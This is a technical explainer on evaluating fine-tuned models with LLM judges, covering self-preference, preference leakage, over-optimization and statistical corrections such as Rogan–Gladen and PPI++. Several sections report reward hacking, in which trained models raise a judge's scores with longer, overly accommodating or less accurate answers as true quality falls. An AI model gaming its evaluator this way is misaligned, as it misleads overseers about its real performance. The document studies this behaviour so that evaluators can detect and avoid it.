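Soumik compared several ways of improving a judge. The simplest is the order swap, where the judge compares the two answers in both orders and the result is a tie if its verdicts disagree. Another has the judge reason step by step before its verdict, and a third has it score each answer on five criteria. The "combined" method uses all three. The table shows percent agreement with the benchmark's labels.

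| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, swap | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, swap | LLMBar, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 |

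Swapping helped a little on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar, largely because of the scoring. People called some MT-Bench pairs ties, so a judge that declares more ties will match more of those labels. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so every tie counts as an error. This loss mostly disappears in a win rate, where a tie counts as half a win. If a judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, its verdicts would also average half a win with a random order. Soumik advises against swapping on tests like LLMBar, but the shop should still swap when it measures a win rate.

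Having the judge reason first is the safest remedy in these results, since it never lowered agreement on either benchmark. The criteria alone changed MT-Bench agreement by between −1.0 and +2.2 points. The combined method produced large gains for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o, and it lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%. A remedy that works for one judge therefore needs to be retested on another.

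Training can also reduce bias. Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B as a judge on pairs where the worse answer had a misleading feature, such as extra length or an invented citation. On JudgeBiasBench, the share of its correct verdicts that flipped fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the misleading features reduced it only to 20.7%. But the benchmark tests the same kinds of bias as the training data, and on JudgeBench the debiased judge was right 49.7% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the judge trained without those features.

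### Good on average, poor at choosing

A judge's scores can correlate well with the true quality of replies even if it always picks the worse of two drafts for the same message. Suppose the model writes two drafts for an easy message and two for a hard one. If both easy drafts are much better than both hard ones, and the judge scores them much higher, its scores will correlate well with quality across all four drafts even if it ranks each pair in the wrong order.

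| | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy message, draft 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Easy message, draft 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Hard message, draft 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hard message, draft 2 | 3 | 4 |

The correlation across all four drafts is 0.92 because the judge correctly gives lower scores to the drafts for the hard message. But for both messages, it scores the worse draft higher than the better one.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this in real data. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within a prompt. To see what this meant in practice, Landesberg let the judge choose one response per prompt and calculated

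recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best response − quality of random choice)

The judge achieved only 21% of the possible improvement. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Landesberg treats the reference scores that came with the dataset as a proxy for true quality.

Part of the problem was that the judge used only about 20 different scores, so it gave two responses to the same prompt the same score about two thirds of the time. When it compared responses directly on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%, although 500 of those pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response and were very easy. In a stricter test with four responses and a limited budget, direct comparison did worse than scoring.

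Easy cases can make a judge look more reliable than it is. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful responses to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart. Reliability also depends on which model is the judge. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and achieved 69% of the possible improvement, while Llama 3.3 70B achieved 19%.

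When a judge compares two models over hundreds of messages, its errors on individual replies partly average out. These errors matter more if the shop uses the judge to label preference pairs for DPO, because each label depends on distinguishing between two drafts of the same reply. The shop should test the judge on pairs of drafts from its own model.

### Tuning the judge can overfit too

A judge whose prompt is tuned until it agrees with people may agree with them only on the examples used for tuning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated the code in software directories from 1 to 5. After its prompt was tuned on 15 directories, the judge gave exactly the same score as the human experts on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched only 51.9% of the reference scores.

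The full set includes the original 15 directories. If the judge still matched 12 of those, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Experts scored only the first 15 directories, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39, so some of the judge's mismatches may reflect that model's mistakes. The original sample was also so small that, even without any tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%.

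Wahi's attempts to improve the judge on all 54 directories also suggest that rewriting the instructions has limited value. The first prompt matched 46.3% of the scores, and four rounds of stricter definitions and extra rules did no better, matching 42.6% to 46.3%. Asking for the explanation before the score raised the figure to 51.9%, only three more directories than the first prompt. This small gain fits Soumik's finding that reasoning first is a safe choice.

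The shop should therefore measure the judge's agreement with its staff on comparisons that it didn't use to improve the prompt.

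## What goes wrong when the judge is not independent of the training?

A judge may score the tuned model too highly if the two models are related or the judge was used in training. In the simplest case, a judge rates its own answers too highly, which researchers call self-preference. Preference leakage can occur when the judge or a related model wrote the SFT examples, because the tuned model has learned a style that the judge scores highly. Over-optimization can occur when the judge labelled the preference pairs or supplied the reward, because training may then raise the scores the judge gives without improving the replies.

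### Do judges prefer their own answers?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng made self-preference widely known with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They found that language models could recognize their own news summaries, and that models that were better at this favoured their own summaries more. However, a model's preference for its own summaries is justified when those summaries are better.

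*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates bias from merit by using maths, factual and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On maths questions where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was rarely wrong. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they did make one, they were more likely to prefer their own wrong answer.

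Some of this may be plain confusion. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to judge the answers, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and calculated

excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

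They repeated the tests of four earlier papers, with 37,448 comparisons, and only 10.4% of the self-preference remained with the control. On news summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to pick an inferior summary when it was their own than when it was another model's. Some larger models still showed a clear bias. Qwen2.5-72B had an excess of 19 points on factual questions, down from 62 without the control, based on only 50 questions. Chen and colleagues had found that reasoning at length before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but the effect was inconsistent with the control in place.

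Newer models show a larger effect in a test that compares judges on the same answer. In Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. The measure of bias was

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

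All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Claude Opus 5's bias was 0.97 places, close to the maximum possible, because the other judges already placed its answers second on average. Hiding the models' names, as the shop does, isn't enough to remove the bias, which averaged 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 on the same questions with names shown.

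The doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows whether each model or its seven rivals ranked them more accurately. A model may write the kind of answer it rates highly as a judge, even if it can't identify the answer as its own. This still distorts a comparison if people prefer other kinds of answers.

Judges can favor their own output even when the criteria are precise. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), judges were asked whether programs would pass particular tests. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark it as a pass if the program was its own rather than an unrelated model's. GPT-5 judged 97% of all tests correctly, so the ratio is large partly because it rarely made this mistake with other models' programs. In a separate test of instruction following, self-preference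 was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked criteria one by one. On medical conversations, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, though the two Llama 4 judges were harder on their own answers than on other models'.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges also favoured models from their own family, in all four families tested, and links much of this effect to the probability the judge assigns to the text. SFT on a model's responses trains the student to write text to which that model assigns high probability, so a model used as a judge may favour its student for the same reason.

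### When the judge wrote the training examples

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then used SFT to train two pretrained models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers separately, so every generator had one student from each pretrained model. The generators then judged pairs of students on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 questions.

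These are the AlpacaEval win rates for two Mistral students:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student | Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge prefers its own student. To measure this, let WR(*i*, *j*) be the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of generator *i*. The preference leakage score is

½ · [(WR(*i*, *i*) − AVG(*i*, *j*)) / AVG(*i*, *j*) + (WR(*j*, *j*) − AVG(*j*, *i*)) / AVG(*j*, *i*)]

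where AVG(*i*, *j*) is the average of WR(*i*, *i*) and WR(*i*, *j*). In the example, the two judges give GPT-4o's student an average win rate of 45.95%, and GPT-4o's own figure is 19.9% higher than that. Gemini's figure for its student is 16.9% above the average of 54.05%. The mean of the two is 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the gap between the judges' win rates, which is 18.3 points here.

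The next table gives the average scores over both sets of questions.

| Generators, also used as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 show almost no leakage, but this doesn't prove they are unbiased. The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it is zero when both overrate the same student equally. Li and colleagues also had three people compare responses to 100 of the questions. Compared with the human verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least.

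The type of training made a big difference. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% after SFT and 5.2% after DPO. It was −2.7% when the model had no training and only saw four of the generator's examples in its prompt. In the SFT runs the students copied the generators' text, whereas in the DPO runs they first had SFT on human-written data, and the generators then only chose between two responses. A student could pick up more of a large model's style if that model wrote the chosen responses for DPO, so the low score doesn't show that DPO is safe.

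Leakage doesn't require the generator and the judge to be the same model:

| Relation of the generator to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Trained on the judge's responses, answering new prompts | 22.3% |
| Trained on the judge's responses, answering the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's or Gemini's responses wrote the examples for a new Mistral model. The original model's influence was almost as strong after this extra step. The more distant relationship in the last row may not be the only reason for its low score. The judges there were older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and less reliable verdicts would also lower the score.

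Mixing in other data reduces the problem. Li and colleagues replaced some of the generator's responses with text written by people or by several other models, keeping the total at 30,000. The leakage score rose with the generator's share, and there was no threshold below which leakage disappeared. Small student models were affected most, perhaps because they learn surface features more easily than substance. Both findings would apply to the shop if it trained a small model on a mixture of staff replies and drafts from a commercial model, then used that commercial model as the judge.

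### Can we remove the leakage?

The judges were mostly about as accurate as chance at recognizing their students' responses. But a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written a response was right 82.4% of the time, so the training had left clear traces in their responses.

Li and colleagues tried to remove these traces by having another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the responses without changing their meaning. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed the style, to 9.8% when it removed the formatting, and to 11.2% when it changed the wording. For Llama and Gemini, removing the style reduced the score only from 18.8% to 14.6%.

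A lower leakage score means that the judges agree more, which doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. A further test used human-labelled comparisons involving models related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT conversations. The measure was

error bias = share of the related model's losses that the judge called wins − share of its wins that the judge called losses

An error bias of zero means that the judge makes both mistakes equally often. Paraphrasing didn't help here:

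| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against bias | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| Correction based on similar labelled examples | 7.3 |

The last method, contextual calibration, worked best, but it requires labelled comparisons from outside the test and still left a bias of 7.3 points. If the shop can choose an unrelated judge, it avoids much of this bias without needing to correct for it.

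Public leaderboards provide little evidence. Li and colleagues compared the rankings of AlpacaEval 2.0 and LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher with AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge than in LMArena's human votes. A difference that small, in three closely related models, could have many other causes. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data to test more models this way, so the controlled experiments are much better evidence than the rankings.

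### When the judge supplies the labels or the reward

A judge's influence can grow during training if its score is what the training maximizes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the score as

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Random noise gives the model nothing consistent to learn. Bias depends on the reply, so a model can learn to increase it, for instance by writing at greater length to please a judge that likes long replies. Here is a made-up example:

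| Training step | True quality | Bias | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 400 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 7.3 |

The judge's score rises throughout training, but the model from step 200 is the best. This is over-optimization, in which a proxy for quality keeps improving after quality itself has stopped improving. Researchers also call it reward hacking when the model exploits faults in the proxy.

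Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023. They let a large reward model stand in for people, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. In one method, best-of-*n*, the model writes *n* responses and the small reward model picks one. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in true quality, as the large reward model measured it, followed

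gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, unrelated to the settings of the same name in LoRA and DPO. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with DPO and related methods, with the decline sometimes starting before the end of the first epoch. Over-optimization can therefore happen even without a separate reward model.

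In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with LLM judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to satisfy written criteria for medical and scientific answers, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge during training. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but had no influence on training.

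Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria. Early in training, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly counted as satisfied since the last check, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A judge's accuracy on the base model's answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy after training, because training pushes the model toward answers that the judge overrates.

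The same happened on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward did not reflect this decline and was still near its maximum at the end.

Even a good judge can't make up for incomplete criteria. After medical training with gpt-oss-120b, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but the same three judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the weight in the criteria went to things an answer should contain, and very little to mistakes it should avoid. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. A rubric for the shop should therefore reward apologies and order details,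 but also penalize false promises and needless text.

One remedy is to vary the criteria during training so that they are harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out a random part of the criteria at every step, and leaving out 30% to 50% worked best. A stronger judge's scores on new types of questions improved by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. These gains are modest, and the stronger judge was also a language model.

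In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to write the next line of everyday conversations. In some runs, another copy of the same model acted as the judge and rewarded lines that matched the meaning and information of what a person had written. The judge's scores rose steadily. Two people then compared 100 lines from each model with the real ones, without knowing which were which.

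| Training | Win rate against the real line |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| SFT on the real lines | 47.25% |
| Reward from the judge | 0% |

The judge had rewarded long, overly accommodating replies that no one would write in a casual conversation. Gandhi and colleagues say the faults worked less well on a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, but give no figures. Their result is an extreme case, because the judge was tiny and training ran for hundreds of steps. Preference labels that a judge makes only once give the model less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses. If the shop repeatedly samples new drafts, has the same judge label them and trains again, it gets closer to this experiment's conditions.

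### Choosing the final judge

The shop can find an unrelated judge for the final test by listing every model that wrote or filtered examples, labelled pairs or helped choose the adapter, then ruling out those models and any related to them. This would rule out GPT-4 as the judge in the finance study, because GPT-4o wrote the rejected answers.

A judge from the base model's family may also bias the comparison. If a shop fine-tunes a Qwen model on its staff's letters, the replies may move away from Qwen's usual style. A Qwen judge could then prefer the base model's replies, which would make the fine-tuning look less successful than it was.

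A judge from a different company isn't necessarily independent of the model being trained. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for evaluation, but warns that the bias may persist because different companies train on overlapping text. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges also overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. The effect is strongest for models from the judge's own provider, but it also occurs with models from other providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found correlated errors even between LLMs and a different kind of judging model.

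Shared errors also limit how much a panel of judges can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, *k* judges are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Many of these items are ambiguous even to people, but the panel was also worth only about two votes on RewardBench. Pombal and colleagues did find that a panel from five families reduced self-preference, mostly because it included good judges, so a small panel can still be worthwhile.

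The final test therefore needs the staff's blind comparisons. These should cover a random sample of the replies, and the staff shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. The shop can also run the judge it used in training on the final comparisons, but only as a check. If the training judge gives the tuned model a win rate of 66% and the outside judge gives it 54%, the model has probably learned some of the training judge's preferences. If both judges give it 66% and the staff give it 50%, the judges probably share a preference that the staff don't have.

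## How can judge errors be corrected and reported?

The shop can also use the staff's blind labels on a random sample of replies to estimate how often the judge is wrong, and then correct the judge's score on all the other replies. The sampled replies, labelled by both people and the judge, form the calibration set. Correction works well with a good judge and enough labels, but it can make a comparison less accurate if the shop measures the judge's error rates on one model's replies and applies them to another's.

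### From the judge's pass rate to the true one

Suppose the staff would call each reply either good or bad, and the judge passes or fails it. The judge's sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of good replies it passes. Its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of bad replies it fails. Youden's J combines them:

*J* = *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that passes 70% of replies at random has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, so its J is 0.

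If a share θ of a model's replies are good, the judge's passes consist of θ*q*₁ good replies and (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀) bad ones. The raw pass rate is therefore

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀) = θ*J* + (1 − *q*₀)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 30% of a model's replies are good, this judge passes 48% of them, and if 90% are good, it passes 84%. Its raw pass rate is correct only when 75% of the replies are good, and is too high for weaker models and too low for stronger ones.

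Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was first a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / *J*

The same formula works for win rates. θ is then the share of comparisons in which people prefer the tuned model, *q*₁ is how often the judge agrees with them in those cases, and *q*₀ is how often it agrees when they prefer the base model. With ties, the calculation needs a separate error rate for every combination of human and judge verdicts, and estimating these rates requires more labels.

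### Why each model needs its own error rates

In an invented example, a model's replies are good 60% of the time both before and after fine-tuning, but the tuned model's bad replies look more polished, so the judge catches fewer of them.

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| J | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Raw pass rate | 62% | 70% |
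| Corrected with the base model's error rates | 60% | 71.4% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 60% | 60% |

The raw scores show a gain of 8 points that doesn't exist. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on the base model's outputs increases this false gain to 11.4 points. Only correcting each model's score with the judge's error rates on that model's own outputs removes it.

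With shared error rates, the term *q*₀ − 1 cancels when we subtract one corrected score from the other, which leaves

corrected difference = (*p*_tuned − *p*_base) / *J*

If J is positive, a shared correction can therefore only enlarge the difference between two models' scores. It cannot change which model scores higher, even when that ranking is wrong.

Reusing a calibration set for new data saves labels, and Lee and colleagues show that it can work as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether the reply is good. Fine-tuning can easily break this condition, for instance if the tuned model picks up a style that the judge overrates.

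### PPI++: starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the human labels as its starting point and uses the judge only to adjust them. A refined version called PPI++ estimates the pass rate as

θ = *h* + λ · (*p*_rest − *p*_cal)

Here *h* is the share of calibration replies that people labelled good, *p*_cal is the judge's pass rate on the same replies, and *p*_rest is its pass rate on the unlabelled replies. If the judge passes a larger share of the unlabelled replies than of the labelled ones, the calibration set probably contained slightly too many bad replies, so the estimate goes up.

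Suppose the staff label 200 of the tuned model's replies and call 58% of them good. The judge passes 67% of those replies and 70% of 2,000 unlabeled ones. With λ = 0.52, the estimate is 58% + 0.52 × (70% − 67%) = 59.6%.

The weight λ depends on the quality of the judge. With *m* labelled replies and *n* others, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the value that gives the smallest variance:

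λ = *n*/(*n* + *m*) · θ(1 − θ)*J* / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

In practice, a program estimates λ from the data. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and PPI++ relies only on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, so it magnifies random error more when the judge is worse. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for a true pass rate of 60%, with 200 human labels and an unlimited number of judge verdicts.

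| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Human labels only | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 17.3 | 3.4 |

With a mediocre judge, the shop would do better to average its human labels alone than to use Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before Rogan–Gladen can beat the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough, though even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons.

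Correction can also add more noise than it removes. When Lee and colleagues ranked six models using GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw scores matched the human ranking in 86% of random splits of the data, and the corrected scores matched it in 46%. With four times as many calibration labels, the corrected scores matched it in 75% of splits and the raw scores in 61%. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never matched the human ranking, and the corrected scores matched it in 37% of splits.

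Chen and colleagues compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a tenth of the votes for calibration. The 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. However, the 41 to 49 calibration votes alone would have given an interval of about 25 points, so adding the judges' verdicts did not make the estimates more precise. GPT-5.2's estimated J was 0.46 when Claude's opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.14 when it was Qwen3-235B. Both estimates are rough because there were so few votes, but the difference is another reason not to reuse error rates for a new pair of models.

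PPI++ needs calibration replies that are a random sample of the replies under test. Suppose the shop reuses labels for an older model's replies, 75% of which were good, while only 50% of the new model's replies are good. With the judge from Lee and colleagues' example, the judge's pass rate falls from 75% to 60%. With a λ of about 0.6, PPI++ estimates 75% − 0.6 × 15% = 66%, which is 16 percentage points too high. Rogan–Gladen gives exactly 50% if the judge's error rates haven't changed. Labeling a fresh random sample for each model avoids this problem.

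### A comparison that came out backwards

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested these corrections on the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. The test compared two unrelated models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, rather than a base model and its tuned version. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The exam's answer key replaced human labels. A third of the questions formed the calibration set, and the shared correction used only Qwen's error rates.

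The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Biology | Interval | Maths | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | | +0.3 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 | −4.6 | −7.8 to −1.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 | −8.9 | −15.6 to −3.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 | −3.7 | −17.6 to +8.1 |
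| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 | −0.9 | −8.4 to +5.9 |
| PPI++, twice the labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 | −0.7 | −5.0 to +3.4 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but Qwen's raw score was much higher. The judge had passed 99% of Qwen's correct solutions and only 75% of Gemma's. The shared correction divided the raw difference by Qwen's J of 0.38, which changed it from −12.7 to about −33, and the resulting confidence interval was far from the true difference. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but Gemma's J was only 0.09, so the interval was too wide to be useful.

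PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead by about 10 points, and both of its intervals miss the true value. Using a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave almost the same overestimate, even though its verdicts were different. This suggests that the error came from the calibration questions, which both judges shared. Gemma may have done unusually well on them by chance, and PPI++ relies mostly on that sample when J is low.

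Some of the judge's apparent errors may also have been good judgments. A model can reach the right letter through faulty reasoning, and a judge that rejects the reasoning then disagrees with the answer key. That would lower J even though the judge assessed the reasoning correctly. The shop faces a similar problem if its staff label replies by one standard and the judge's prompt describes another.

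### Checking J before trusting the correction

Fiedler recommends calculating J for each of the two models and the difference between them, ΔJ. A low J means any corrected score is fragile. A ΔJ far from zero means the models can't share error rates. In biology, ΔJ was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, so the check would have clearly shown that the models couldn't share error rates.

A ΔJ near zero doesn't make sharing safe. In maths, the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.25 to 0.02, which includes zero, but the shared correction still reported a clear lead for Qwen when the two models were almost equal. Fiedler derives a formula for the error that a shared correction introduces. If the shop applies the base model's error rates to the tuned model, it is

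error = [θ · Δ*q*₁ − (1 − θ) · Δ*q*₀] / *J*

Here θ is the tuned model's true pass rate, each Δ is the tuned model's value minus the base model's, and J is the base model's value. In our invented example, this gives 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.7, or 11.4 percentage points.

The formula also shows that ΔJ can be zero even when the judge is more lenient with the tuned model. Suppose sensitivity rises from 0.8 to 0.9 for the tuned model and specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.7. J is 0.6 for both models, so ΔJ is zero. But if both models' true pass rate is 60%, their raw scores differ by 10 points, and the shared correction widens the gap to 16.7 points. A judge biased toward the tuned model's style would produce this pattern, so the shop should compare sensitivity and specificity as well as J.

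Judge scores can need correction even when they agree well with human scores overall. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) had a panel of six language models grade 860 student essays on four topics. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the panel's weighted kappa with trained human raters was 0.66, which researchers often describe as substantial agreement. The panel's raw scores showed a significant difference between two of the topics (*p* = 0.0003), but the human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.47). The panel had overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another. A prediction-powered inference (PPI) correction removed the false finding.

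### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval for a corrected score has to reflect two sources of chance: which messages are in the test, and which replies the staff happened to label. The bootstrap handles both by repeating the whole calculation on resampled data:

1. Draw test messages at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. For each message drawn, include both models' replies.
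2. Do the same separately with the calibration messages, and recalculate the error rates or λ from this new sample.
3. Calculate the corrected difference between the models.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

The two replies to each message should be drawn together because some messages are hard for any model. If a hard set of messages lowers both scores by 3 points, the difference between them stays the same. Drawing the two models' replies separately would treat that shared variation as noise in the comparison. If one customer sent several messages, the shop should draw customers instead of single messages.

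The bootstrap is unreliable with small samples. In Arawjo's simulations, most bootstrap intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 items, and for paired pass-or-fail data, none contained the true value as often as it should, even with 100 items. Intervals designed for small samples are a better choice for small tests, and Arawjo's free program evalstats selects them automatically.

A small calibration set can also make the judge look perfect. If the judge agrees with the staff on all 30 labelled replies, no bootstrap resample will contain an error, even though the true error rate could be as high as about 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial disagreements for each model, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

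None of this accounts for differences between training runs. The shop can ignore those differences if it only wants to know whether one finished adapter is better than the base model. But to claim that rank 64 works better than rank 16, it should train several adapters at each rank with different random seeds. Suppose three runs with the same settings have win rates of 54%, 57% and 63%. Their average is 58%, with a 95% interval of ±11 points, and testing on more messages would hardly narrow that interval if most of the spread comes from training.

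### How many messages, and how many human labels?

Suppose the tuned model's true win rate is 55%, and the shop wants an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that it differs from 50%. If people judged every comparison and there were no ties, it would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784 messages

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the change. The 0.25 is the variance of a result that is a win half the time. The required number of messages is inversely proportional to the square of the change to be detected, so 196 messages are enough for a 10-point change. Ties reduce the variance, so if 30% of comparisons are ties and each counts as half a win, about 550 messages are enough for the 5-point change.

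Comparing two adapters takes more data. If each is compared with the base model on a separate set of messages, detecting a 5-point difference between their win rates takes about 1,570 messages per adapter. Testing both on the same messages reduces this number, by half if the correlation between their results is 0.5.

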